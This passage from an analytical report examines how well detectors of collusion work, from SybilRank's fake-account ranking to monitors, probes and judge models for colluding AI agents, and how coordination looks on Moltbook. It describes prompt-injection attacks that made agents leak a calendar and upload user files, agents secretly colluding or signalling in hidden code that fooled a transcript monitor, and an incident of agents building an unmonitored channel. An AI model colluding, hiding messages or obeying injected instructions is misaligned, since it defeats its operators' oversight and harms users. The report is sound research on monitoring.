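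SybilRank reverses guilt by association. It starts from accounts known to be real and spreads trust from them. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. Fake accounts can easily befriend each other, but they usually have few friends among real accounts, so little trust reaches them. After a small number of rounds, the system divides each account's trust by its number of friends, because accounts with more friends collect more trust, and ranks the accounts by the result. Like the averaging of Adam's contacts, the spreading has to stop before all the scores become equal.

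A group of real users could also end up with little trust if it had few links to the rest of the network. To prevent this, the researchers divided Tuenti's 11 million users into 595 communities, inspected four accounts in each, and started with those that proved to be real.

They then checked the 2,000 accounts with the least trust, and all were fake. For the rest, they inspected 100 random accounts from each group of 50,000. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 were fake, as were about 90 per cent of the lowest 200,000. Further up the list, the share fell abruptly to about 50 per cent and then to about 10 per cent.

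Cao and colleagues estimated that Tuenti's staff could check the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts in about 570 hours and find 180,000 fakes. Finding as many through users' reports would have taken about 10,300 hours.

The main reason for this success was that fakes were common. About 20,000 of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were real. If nearly all of Tuenti's other accounts were real, its false-positive rate was about 0.18 per cent. SKYNET had the same rate at first, but couriers were so rare that almost all of its alarms would have been false. At Tuenti, at least 1.6 per cent of all accounts were fake, and 90 per cent of those flagged were fake. If Tuenti had had only 100 fakes and SybilRank had flagged them all at the same false-positive rate, more than 99 per cent of the flagged accounts would have been real.

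Tuenti also had reliable seeds. It needed only real users, and it had many of them, whereas an intelligence agency has to find a terrorist before it can follow that person's contacts. A mistake in choosing seeds did limited damage because the system spread its initial trust over many accounts.

Checking was also quick. An employee could review up to 350 reports an hour by looking at things like photographs, posts and friends, so a person could check each account before Tuenti suspended it. Tuenti could also ask suspicious users to solve a short puzzle that is hard for a program but takes a real user a few seconds. An FBI agent who received a phone number from the NSA had no test as quick or as conclusive.

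Tuenti's invitation-only membership also helped SybilRank, because every fake account began with a link to whoever had invited it, often another fake. On the Chinese network RenRen, by contrast, 70 per cent of the fakes found in one study had no links to other fakes. Most of the fakes that SybilRank found were also badly disguised, and 80 per cent of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts had at most ten friends.

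SybilRank missed fakes that had befriended many real users. Tuenti kept the total number of fakes confidential, so there is no published recall. Boshmaf (2016) describes a later system, Íntegro, which also predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes. When Tuenti tried it, its precision was up to ten times SybilRank's. Since precision can't exceed 100 per cent, SybilRank's must have been 10 per cent or less in at least part of that comparison, far below the 90 per cent in the first test.

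Facebook detected fake accounts from how people responded to their friend requests, another signal that is hard for a fake to control. *Friend or Faux* (2020) reports that this method had an AUC above 0.9 for new accounts that had sent only a few requests. It can therefore catch fakes before they make the real friends that would protect them from SybilRank, but the AUC doesn't show how many real newcomers it would flag.

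## Experiments on detecting collusion among AI agents

Tuenti already had fake accounts to find, but researchers who test detectors on AI agents mostly have to create the collusion themselves, usually by secretly instructing some of the agents to work against the others. Collusion is very common in most of their tests.

### Checking nodes, links and paths

SentinelAgent, the monitor that He and colleagues built, checks an execution graph at three levels. At each node, it checks whether the agent or tool has kept to its role. On each link, it looks for messages with hidden instructions. It also compares whole paths through the graph with a library of risky paths that a language model drafts and security staff revise.

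One of the two test systems answers email. A classifier agent sorts incoming messages, a summariser tells the user about the important ones, and a responder answers routine ones. In one attack, a stranger sent an email with a link to a malicious website and asked for it to be forwarded to someone else, and the responder forwarded it. In another, a stranger asked what the user was doing at that moment, and the responder checked the user's calendar and told the stranger.

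Both attacks followed the same path as harmless emails, from the classifier to the responder and out again. SentinelAgent therefore had to rely on the content of the messages and the responder's requests to its tools. The graph helped show where to look, but its shape was the same as in ordinary work, as in the example of the coder and the reviewer.

In the other system, Magentic-One, a text file contained a fake error message saying that the only way to read the file was to run it as a program. The agents ran it, and it uploaded one of the user's files to an outside server. In all three cases, an outsider deceived agents that were trying to do their jobs. These tests don't show whether SentinelAgent would detect agents that were cooperating against their operator.

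He and colleagues recognised that treating every unexpected path as an attack would cause many false positives, so their monitor looks for specific risky paths instead. When it finds one, it rechecks the nodes and links on that path with a lower threshold. If it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to security staff. This should catch more attacks, but it could create a lot of work when a risky path is also a common one, as in the email system, where every routine reply takes such a path. The evaluation doesn't show how many routine replies the staff would have to read.

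### Agents that back each other up

Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, tested a detector on teams of five agents, two of which had secret instructions to cooperate. Each team had up to three rounds of discussion to answer a question in mathematics, programming or general knowledge. In some tests the pair created a false consensus by endorsing each other's wrong answer and questioning anyone who disagreed. In others they attacked one member's credibility, or rejected whatever anyone else said. On average, these attacks misled the team in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, compared with 27 to 47 per cent when the two attackers acted separately.

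GroupGuard starts by labelling every message as support, a question or information, and builds a graph from the labels. To find a false consensus, it looks for sets of agents that often support each other and gives each set C a score:

S(C) = α × loyalty + (1 − α) × aggression.

Loyalty is the average strength of support between members of the set, aggression is the average strength of their questioning of everyone else, and α is normally 0.5. Agents with suspicious scores must then answer multiple-choice questions designed to expose attackers. In one, a colleague calls your schedule unreasonable, and the answers range from thanking them to gathering allies to rebut them in the group chat. If an agent fails the test, GroupGuard permanently removes its outgoing links, so no other agent receives its messages.

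The graph score is vulnerable to clutter, meaning honest interactions that look like collusion. If two honest agents get a sum right and a third gets it wrong, the two will support each other and question the third, just as colluders would. Some of the conflict is also built into the experiment, because on general-knowledge questions one agent acts as an evaluator and is told to look for flaws in another agent's proposal.

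The published rules for detecting attacks on a single victim also include an odd condition, that the victim receives at least two standard deviations more criticism than average. In a team of five, nobody can be more than two standard deviations above the team's own average, so the condition could almost never be met unless the average came from other teams. Accuracy barely changed when Tao and colleagues raised the threshold to three and then four, which suggests that the condition had little effect on detection.

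GroupGuard also requires that the attacks come from few agents. It measures this by the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is agent i's share of the attacks, and the entropy must be below 0.6. With natural logarithms, it is 0 for a lone critic and 0.69 for two colluders who share the attacks equally, so the rule would keep the critic as a suspect and miss the pair.

The graph layer alone had an accuracy of 63.4 per cent against a false consensus. If this figure counts agents, a detector that called every agent innocent would have scored 60 per cent. Adding the multiple-choice test raised accuracy to 83.2 per cent, so most of the improvement over that baseline came from questioning the suspects. Tuenti used a puzzle for suspicious users in a similar way.

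Tao and colleagues also report precision and recall for 15 combinations of attack and question set. Precision ranged from 71 to 90 per cent, and they concluded that this was high enough to ensure that GroupGuard does not often mistake legitimate agents for attackers. But precision is easy to achieve when two agents in five are guilty. Assuming again that the figures count agents, the false-positive rate f follows from the recall t and the precision p:

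f = (2/3) × t × (1 − p)/p,

where 2/3 is the ratio of guilty to innocent agents. For a false consensus on general-knowledge questions, recall was 88.8 per cent and precision 78.3 per cent, which gives a false-positive rate of 16 per cent. Over all 15 combinations the rate runs from 7 to 20 per cent, with an average of about 13 per cent. GroupGuard therefore silences about one innocent agent in eight.

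These innocent agents were all in teams under attack. Tao and colleagues give no detection results for teams without attackers, where the false-positive rate might be lower because no one is provoking conflict. If the rate were the same and the errors were independent, GroupGuard would silence at least one member in about half of harmless teams of five. At that rate, if one agent in 1,000 were colluding, less than 1 per cent of the agents it silenced would be colluders.

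The GroupGuard paper compares its method with G-Safeguard, which uses a graph neural network. This network represents each agent as a list of numbers, repeatedly updates each list using those of the agent's neighbours, and learns from labelled examples which of the resulting lists indicate an attacker. This is like averaging the scores of Adam's contacts, except that the program learns how to combine them. It needs many labelled examples, which are hard to obtain.

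Each of the nine comparisons, one for every pairing of an attack with a language model, covered 500 questions. G-Safeguard's accuracy ranged from 71 to 86 per cent, and GroupGuard's from 71 to 88 per cent. The largest gap between the two in any comparison was 2.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Both were more accurate in every comparison than AutoDefense, which analyses the text of messages without a graph and scored between 54 and 79 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that knowing which agents support which others adds useful information to the text of their messages, although GroupGuard could also question its suspects, which may explain part of its advantage.

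Researchers have also built GAMMAF, a common test bed for comparing graph-based detectors. Testing detectors on larger teams of agents would be useful. Tao and colleagues report accuracies of 83.2, 85.4 and 88.0 per cent for teams of 20, but these are identical to their detection results for teams of five, so they may be a mistake.

### Comparing actions with the best joint result

A group's actions can also reveal collusion. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents tasks for which a computer can calculate the best joint result. In one task, agents acting for software engineers divide up jobs according to skill and available time.

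An agent's regret is the number of extra points it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. If two suspected colluders in a team of six have zero regret and the other four agents each have a regret of 3, the coalition advantage is 3. Separately, a judge model, GPT-5.4, reads the messages and scores them from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion is central to the discussion).

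Judging collusion by agents' messages often gives a different result from judging it by their actions. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then chose harmless actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Someone reading the messages would raise an alarm that someone checking only the actions would not. The alarm is false only if making a plan doesn't count as collusion.

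In their most useful experiment for studying false positives, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude. The pair's advantage increased in 11 of 19 models, which the researchers count as collusion in actions. But if the channel had no effect, about half the models would show an increase by chance, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. The researchers found no reliable increase across the models in their statistical test. They found a significant increase when they repeated the experiment 50 times with GPT-4.1 mini, but they had picked that model because its first result was high.

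The judge's scores, however, rose reliably, by an average of 0.51 points. Nakamura and colleagues interpret this mainly as attempted collusion, but the rise could also reflect mistakes by the judge. In one message from a private channel, whose language they describe as more benign, an agent suggests that the pair choose different tasks so that they can cover more ground, which is what an operator would want. The researchers also concede that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of having another place to talk.

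People find this hard to judge too. Three annotators rated the same 36 conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.76 on whether collusion had occurred and 0.51 on whether agents had tried or planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others elsewhere. The judge model agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. A detector's measured error rate will therefore depend partly on who labeled the conversations.

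Colosseum also requires the auditor to know which agents to suspect. There are 15 possible pairs in a team of six and 4,950 among 100 agents. An operator who calculated every pair's advantage would always find some that had done unusually well, if only because they happened to get good tasks. Nakamura and colleagues don't report a recall or false-positive rate for the method.

### Reading the models' activations

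Some colluding agents might behave normally and write nothing suspicious. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, looked instead at activations, the numbers a language model calculates internally as it processes text. Only someone who can see inside every model, such as a company that runs its own agents, can do this.

Their test, NARCBench, uses teams of four agents, two of which have secret instructions to collude. The training examples are committee meetings. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients gets a liver, and two members secretly favour the patient preferred by the hospital's largest benefactor. The researchers use these meetings to fit a probe, a weighted sum of activations that gives colluders high scores and honest agents low ones.

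They then had to turn four scores into one verdict on the team, and tried five ways of doing so. The simplest takes the highest score. Another, Deception Split, puts the scores in order from s₁, the highest, to s₄ and calculates

½(s₁ + s₂) − ½(s₃ + s₄).

This follows from a standard statistical test if exactly two agents are colluding and the scores are independent and normally distributed. But because it picks the top two agents based on their scores, even an honest team gets a result above 0. If four honest agents' scores are random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the expected result is about 1.3. The threshold has to allow for this.

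The table shows the range of AUCs across the five methods. The unfamiliar tasks include reviewing code, recommending shares and writing news stories. In the blackjack games, one player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through casual conversation, in a code the two invent for each game.

| Model | Familiar committee meetings | Unfamiliar tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
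| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

Detection was nearly perfect in meetings like those used for training, but much less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where it was no better than guessing for one model and method. On a research task with GPT-OSS, the method that takes the highest score had an AUC of 0.12, so it usually gave honest teams higher scores than colluding ones.

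The best result in each row also overstates what an operator could expect, because an operator has to choose a method in advance. A method that compares the agents' activations with each other was the best on unfamiliar tasks for GPT-OSS and the worst for the other three models. Rose and colleagues expected something like this, since no known statistical test is best for every group size and signal strength.

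Collusion was harder to detect in larger teams. With eight agents instead of four, but still two colluders, Deception Split's AUC on unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.58 for Qwen3-32B, and the best of the five methods reached only 0.64. Detection remained almost perfect in blackjack, though.

To stop the probe from simply recognising the wording of the secret instructions, Rose and colleagues varied the names, the motives and the style of the instructions, and made some honest agents argue forcefully. As a check, they trained another probe to separate two random groups of honest agents, and it failed, as expected. They also removed 14 of the 50 committee meetings with secret instructions because the pair had refused or had not clearly colluded. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the ambiguous cases that would arise in real monitoring.

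A bigger gap in NARCBench is that it includes no honest agents with a good reason to talk privately, such as two doctors discussing a patient's confidential history. The colluders always had a private conversation beforehand and the honest agents never did, so a probe that detected secrecy rather than collusion could do just as well on the tests and then flag the doctors every time.

### Judges that read the conversation

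Rose and colleagues also asked language models to find the card counters by reading what the players said in 20 games with collusion and 20 without.

| Judge and what it was given | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B, general instructions | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, description of card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma-4 31B, general instructions | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, general instructions | 20 | 20 |
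| Claude Sonnet 5, description of card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, examples from committee meetings | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |

Hidden communication can defeat a monitor that reads transcripts, as it did here with Qwen3-32B. But false positives were just as easy to produce. When given general instructions to look for anything suspicious, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including all 20 in which the players were just chatting about their luck. Its recall was 100 per cent, but reporting that figure alone would hide the false positives that made the monitor useless.

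Claude made no mistakes when it had seen examples of card counting, but providing examples requires the operator to know in advance what kind of collusion to expect. Even then, 20 honest games are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A judge that wrongly flags 14 per cent of honest games would still have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing all 20.

### When nobody tells the agents to collude

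All the colluders in NARCBench had instructions to collude. To test whether the probes also work without such instructions, Rose and colleagues used a setting designed by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents decide over ten rounds whether to accept each other's work. A software bug stops the agents from sending each other enough information to check the work properly, and some accept it anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. The five methods had AUCs from 0.49 to 0.73, and three did no better than chance.

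This may be partly a problem with the labels. Rose and colleagues define collusion as something a group of at least two agents does, but here they counted any round in which at least one agent colluded. A reviewer who approves work without being able to check it may be colluding or just careless, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know which it was. A judge model detected stated collusive reasoning in only two of the 229 rounds, so reading the transcripts would rarely settle the question.

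Another experiment imitated a 2026 incident in which AI agents confined to separate test environments built an unmonitored channel and coordinated attacks on outside systems. It tested whether any of four agents sharing a message board would answer a note asking for help with an exploit. Across all 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution. The AUCs were between 0.55 and 0.74, but these figures mean very little with so few positive cases.

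### How common collusion was in the tests

The message-board experiment is the only one in which collusion was rare:

| Test | What the share counts | Positive cases | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SentinelAgent, each system | Types of path listed | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| GroupGuard | Agents in a team | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Colosseum, with instructions to collude | Agents in a team | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| NARCBench, committee meetings | Runs | 36 of 86 | 42% |
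| NARCBench, unfamiliar tasks (Qwen3-32B) | Runs | 30 of 66 | 45% |
| NARCBench, blackjack | Runs | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Accepting unchecked work | Rounds | 229 of 480 | 48% |
| Answering a note on a message board | Runs | At most 4 of 1,152 | 0.3% |

The papers differ in what they report about innocent agents. Rose and colleagues tested their detectors on harmless runs and give false-alarm counts for the judges that read blackjack conversations. Nakamura and colleagues measured how the judge's scores changed when ordinary agents got a private channel, but they did not set a threshold, so their results don't include a false-positive rate. Tao and colleagues provide enough information to calculate a rate, but only for innocent agents in teams under attack. He and colleagues provide no such information. No paper gives a false-positive rate for agents that coordinate closely and privately for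 a legitimate reason, which is the behavior most likely to cause false alarms in a real deployment.

### From a test to a million runs

Rose and colleagues report one result at a threshold that an operator might choose. For Llama-3.1-70B on unfamiliar tasks, the best method had a recall of 38 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In a test with 30 collusive runs and 36 harmless ones, these rates would give about 11 correct alarms and, on average, less than one false alarm.

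Suppose an operator uses the same detector on a million runs, of which ten are collusive. It would catch about four of them and flag about 10,000 harmless runs, so only one alarm in 2,600 would be correct. A detector that caught 90 per cent of collusive runs would find nine of the ten but would still raise about 10,000 false alarms.

Nobody knows how common collusion is among deployed agents, so the next table applies the precision formula to several possible rates of collusion. The false-positive rate is 1 per cent throughout.

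| Collusive runs per million | Correct alarms at 38% recall | False alarms | Precision at 38% recall | Precision at 90% recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 9,990 | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 3,800 | 9,900 | 28% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 38,000 | 9,000 | 81% | 91% |

If one run in ten were collusive, the detector would be good enough for many purposes. That rate could be realistic for a company that tests its agents in situations that encourage collusion. In ordinary work, collusion is probably much rarer, so nearly all the alarms would be false.

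The 1 per cent rate is uncertain. The unfamiliar tasks had only 36 harmless runs, so a single false alarm would give a rate of 2.8 per cent. Even a threshold that flagged none of the 36 could have a true false-positive rate of about 8 per cent, which would produce 80,000 false alarms in a million harmless runs instead of 10,000. Recall is also uncertain. Rose and colleagues cite a later study by Das and colleagues in which colluders knew that someone was monitoring them. The probes still ranked them well, but recall at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

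If ten runs in a million are collusive, the false-positive rate would have to be about four in a million for half the alarms to be correct. Researchers would need nearly 800,000 harmless runs without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector's rate is this low. A large operator could collect that many, but someone would have to be sure they were harmless.

Rose and colleagues suggest gathering evidence over several interactions instead of judging each run separately, though they have not yet tested this on a large scale. In principle, it could help a great deal. If one team in 100,000 colludes in every run, and the detector's errors are independent between runs, each alarm multiplies the odds of collusion by 38 (0.38/0.01) and each run without an alarm multiplies them by about 0.63 (0.62/0.99). For a colluding team, the odds would typically reach 1 to 1 after about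 11 runs.

However, as with monthly screening of the same people, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Two innocent agents that handle confidential records may talk privately in every run, and each new alarm would make them look guiltier.

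## What deployed AI agents show about ordinary coordination

An operator of deployed agents has to find out how common collusion is and how often harmless agents behave like colluding ones, whereas a researcher who plants collusion in a test already knows how much is there. Several research teams have looked for evidence on Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that opened in January 2026 and is meant only for AI agents.

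Many of Moltbook's agents are not independent, because they share an owner. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents per account. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and some owners give their agents more freedom than others. People also evaded the site's checks to run spam campaigns. If 50 agents post the same advertisement at once, the most likely explanation is that one owner is running a script. Those accounts would be a covert network, but the agents wouldn't be colluding, because they would be doing what their operator wants.

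### Telling agents from their owners

Li tried to measure how much of the agents' activity people directed. The software behind most of these agents wakes them at intervals of four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. This ratio is 0 for perfectly even gaps and about 1 for posts at random times. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3 per cent) and agents above 1 as influenced by people (54.8 per cent), and treated the rest as ambiguous.

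But an agent can be irregular without human help. If it wakes every four hours and posts at random a quarter of the time, its ratio is 0.87, so Li would not class it as autonomous unless it posted more than three-quarters of the times it woke. The site also shut down for 44 hours during the two-week study. An agent that posted exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown would have a ratio of about 1.1 if the shutdown counted as a gap, and would seem to be under human influence. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a person can schedule an advertisement to post every four hours.

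Li used the shutdown to test the method, because owners had to log their agents back in afterwards. However, the paper gives conflicting accounts. It reports that 88 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, which suggests that human-run agents returned first, but it also says that the regular agents resumed before people did. Timing also had no clear relationship with the two other signs of human involvement, the content of posts and the profiles of owners. Li concluded that each sign reflects a different kind of influence, but the same result would appear if timing were a poor measure of human influence.

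### Counting suspicious accounts

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, and Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, looked for "puppets", accounts that one owner runs as a group. Their results depend heavily on what they counted as a sign:

| Study | Agents | Signs required | Agents flagged |
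|---|---:|---|---:|
| Zhang and colleagues | 27,269 | At least one of: similar names, similar active times, duplicate text | 13.7% |
| Lu and colleagues | 174,458 | At least one of: very heavy posting, rapid bursts, duplicate text, synchronised posts | 66.1% |
| Lu and colleagues | 174,458 | At least two of the same four | 37.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | 174,458 | At least three of the same four | 0.02% |

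Some of the cases are hard to explain innocently, such as a cryptocurrency message that Zhang and colleagues found 2,411 times under 136 names. Similar active times are weaker evidence of coordination. Activity on the site peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, so agents whose owners live in the same time zone will tend to be active together even if the owners have never met. Zhang and colleagues give no error rate for their figure of 13.7 per cent.

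Lu and colleagues inspected 200 of the agents they had flagged and judged that 94 per cent were puppets. If that holds for all 115,232 flagged agents, about 6,900 of them were innocent. Even if all 59,226 unflagged agents were innocent too, the false-positive rate would be at least 10 per cent. Precision was high despite this because, by the same estimate, most agents on Moltbook were puppets. If only one agent in 1,000 were a puppet, the same false-positive rate would mean that less than 1 per cent of flagged agents were puppets. Lu and colleagues did not estimate what share of all puppets they had flagged, because nobody has a list of Moltbook's real puppets.

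Most of these flags also have little to do with coordination. About 98,500 agents had posted at least three times in a row with less than a second between posts. Lu and colleagues reasoned that a person could not post that fast, but speed is not very suspicious on a site for AI agents. About 81,000 agents had posted near-duplicate text, which can include an agent repeating itself. Only 27 had taken part in synchronised posting, in which more than ten agents post in one thread within five seconds.

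### What harmless coordination looks like

Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (*MoltGraph*, 2026) recorded 11,874 Moltbook agents over 30 days. They counted a coordination episode whenever at least five agents commented or voted on the same item within ten minutes, and found 5,479 episodes on posts. A typical episode involved about nine agents and lasted four minutes. Excluding accounts known to be linked to the platform itself removed more than half of the coordinated posts, leaving 2,375. They stress that coordination can be harmless. They used the site's spam markings as a rough guide to suspicious activity, but warn that these are not ground truth.

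Popularity alone can produce an episode. The most discussed post in the data had comments from 895 agents. If they had all commented at random times within one day, an average ten-minute period would have included about six of them, more than the definition requires. Shared schedules could have the same effect. If 1,000 agents with unrelated owners all wake on the hour and 1 per cent comment on the top post, ten comments will arrive almost together.

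Mukherjee and colleagues found that coordinated posts got about six times as much early engagement as similar posts without a coordination episode. They present this as an association rather than proof that coordination attracts attention. The association is also partly circular, because a post can have an episode only if it gets a lot of engagement in a short time.

Tightly knit groups are normal on Moltbook as well. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports much more clustering there than in nearly all the human networks used for comparison. Mukherjee and colleagues built a graph that links every pair of agents that took part in the same episode. On average, 61 per cent of the pairs of agents linked to a given agent were also linked to each other. Some of this clustering comes from how they built the graph, since one episode with nine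 agents creates 36 links and 84 triangles.

In other respects the agents resemble people. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical regularities of human online communities, such as a very uneven spread of activity. A detector built for human platforms might therefore work normally when it relies on one feature but constantly raise false alarms when it relies on another.

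Estimates of how often contact is mutual vary widely. Li found that 1 per cent of links went both ways, Zhang and colleagues found 4 per cent, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) gives 20 per cent. The studies covered different periods and did not all define a link in the same way. Two agents that regularly answer each other would be unusual if the true figure were 1 per cent, but not if it were 20 per cent. An operator who set a threshold using one of these graphs could get a very different false-positive rate on another.

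Moltbook is also a public forum. Agents that process a company's invoices or a hospital's records have reasons to exchange private messages that forum agents don't, so Moltbook data can't show how often agents in workplaces coordinate privately for legitimate reasons.

### Linked accounts that companies have banned

AI companies can see more than outside researchers can. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its model Claude and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic linked the accounts through internet addresses, request details, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It noted that a single prompt could look harmless, but the pattern was clear when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

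Shared infrastructure can also connect innocent people. One service that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. If Anthropic had treated everyone behind those accounts as part of the scheme, it would have made the same mistake as an investigator who suspects everyone who uses a shop's telephone. Anthropic does not report an error rate for its method.

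OpenAI has reported similar work. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. Its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two clusters of banned ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Its October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes a Russian campaign and an Iranian one.

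The Russian campaign shows that a covert organisation can have innocent members. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the campaign's operators recruited people in Latin America to work for a fake research centre. OpenAI believed that these employees did their research in good faith, without knowing who was behind the centre. Contact chaining from the operators would reach the employees almost immediately.

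Appeals provide a little evidence on how often bans are mistaken. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of reasons. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 per cent of the appeals but only 0.4 per cent of the bans. If bans without an appeal were wrong just as often as bans with one, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The real number is probably lower, because wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal. None of these figures is a false-positive rate, because calculating one would require the number of innocent accounts that Anthropic examined.

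These companies mostly caught people using AI models in secret, and the Moltbook researchers mostly looked for people running groups of agents, so the rate at which agents collude against their own operators is still unknown. It isn't zero, because agents in separate test environments built a hidden channel in the 2026 incident that Rose and colleagues imitated.

### Whether links help when the nodes are AI agents

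Jensen and colleagues give four conditions for links to improve detection: homophily, links between the guilty, errors that are independent of the links, and records that are hard to avoid. All four conditions can fail to hold for AI agents.

Homophily is low when a system's designer tells every agent to work with every other. Suppose two agents in a team of five are colluding, and all five exchange messages. If a detector averages each agent's score with its neighbours' scores, all five get the same result, because each average covers the same five agents. The detector can no longer distinguish the two colluders from the other three. It also becomes slightly worse at identifying colluding teams. If colluders' first scores are 1.5 standard deviations above those of honest agents, the averages of colluding teams are 1.3 standard deviations above those of honest ones.

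Lu and colleagues' experiments show that the shape of such a graph may reveal little. The researchers assigned agents based on 22 language models to discussion groups with fixed structures and asked them to consider a rule about how to present technical arguments. The structure of the groups was therefore nearly the same whichever model they used. But the share of agents that adopted the rule ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the model, and an operator who saw only the graph could not have predicted this.

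The second condition fails completely when colluding agents don't communicate. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* cites a 2020 study in which Calvano and colleagues simulated competing pricing programs. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages or being programmed to collude.

Investigators can still look at results. The same paper cites research on public contracts in which machine learning separated rigged tenders from honest ones, using features such as the spread of the bids and whether firms took turns to win. The researchers needed data on known cartels to do this. An operator would also need to know what normal competition looks like, and the paper points out that new uses of AI may have no such baseline.

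If the operator instead links agents that behave alike, the third condition becomes a problem. Two copies of one model with similar instructions will often make the same choices, and a detector will often make the same mistake about both. In the simplified calculation based on Jensen and colleagues' model, averaging nine scores raised the separation between guilty and innocent people from 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. That assumed independent errors. If the errors of any two of the nine have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is not 1/9 but

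(1 + 8ρ)/9.

At a correlation of 0.22, the separation is back to 1.5, so the links add nothing. At 0.5, it is only 1.1, and the operator would do better to ignore the links. Errors do harm when agents share them with their neighbours but not with everyone else, as when one company builds a whole team from the same model and instructions. An error that affects every agent equally does no harm, because the operator can raise the threshold to allow for it.

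*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* describes distinguishing coordination from correlation as the fundamental difficulty in monitoring AI agents. It suggests combining different models in one system, and cites a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language-model agents. Variety would probably also make a detector's errors less alike, a separate claim that an operator could check by measuring the correlation between neighbouring agents' scores in runs known to be harmless.

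AI agents come closer to meeting the fourth condition, but only within one operator's system. An agent can't easily keep a message out of a log that the operator controls, although it might signal through the timing or order of its actions. But identity is much easier to change for an agent than for a terrorist, who can switch phones but is still the same person with the same relatives. The same paper notes that a developer can copy, modify or restart an agent with almost no effort, and could alter "Model A" by 1 per cent and release it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. Anthropic had this problem with the resellers' accounts. Each time it banned one, a new one replaced it.

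The ease of creating identities also distorts error counts. If one innocent owner gives 88 agents the same unusual instructions, a single misunderstanding can produce 88 false alarms. A guilty owner can spread suspicious activity across 88 accounts so that none stands out.

Even a correct alarm may not reveal who is responsible. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* calls this the attribution problem and notes that it is hard to tell which part of a model's training led to collusion. The cause could also be an owner's instructions or a deceptive message from an outsider. If the operator shuts down the flagged agent and starts another copy with the same instructions, the collusion may resume.

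Some measures against collusion would make detection harder. The paper suggests giving agents changing pseudonyms so that they can't form lasting partnerships, while Hammond and colleagues want permanent identifiers so that investigators can trace what agents did. An operator could do both by hiding the permanent identifiers from the agents and keeping a private list of which pseudonyms belong to which agent, but this would be harder if several companies ran the agents.

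### What operators can do that intelligence agencies can't

Operators have several advantages over people who search for terrorists, but the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

Keeping full logs is already practical in a system with one operator, as SentinelAgent showed in its two test systems, and Anthropic's investigation shows how useful private records can be. Logs that cover several operators are still mainly a proposal. Public data are a poor substitute for such logs, since 39 per cent of the comments Li collected on Moltbook had no author's name.

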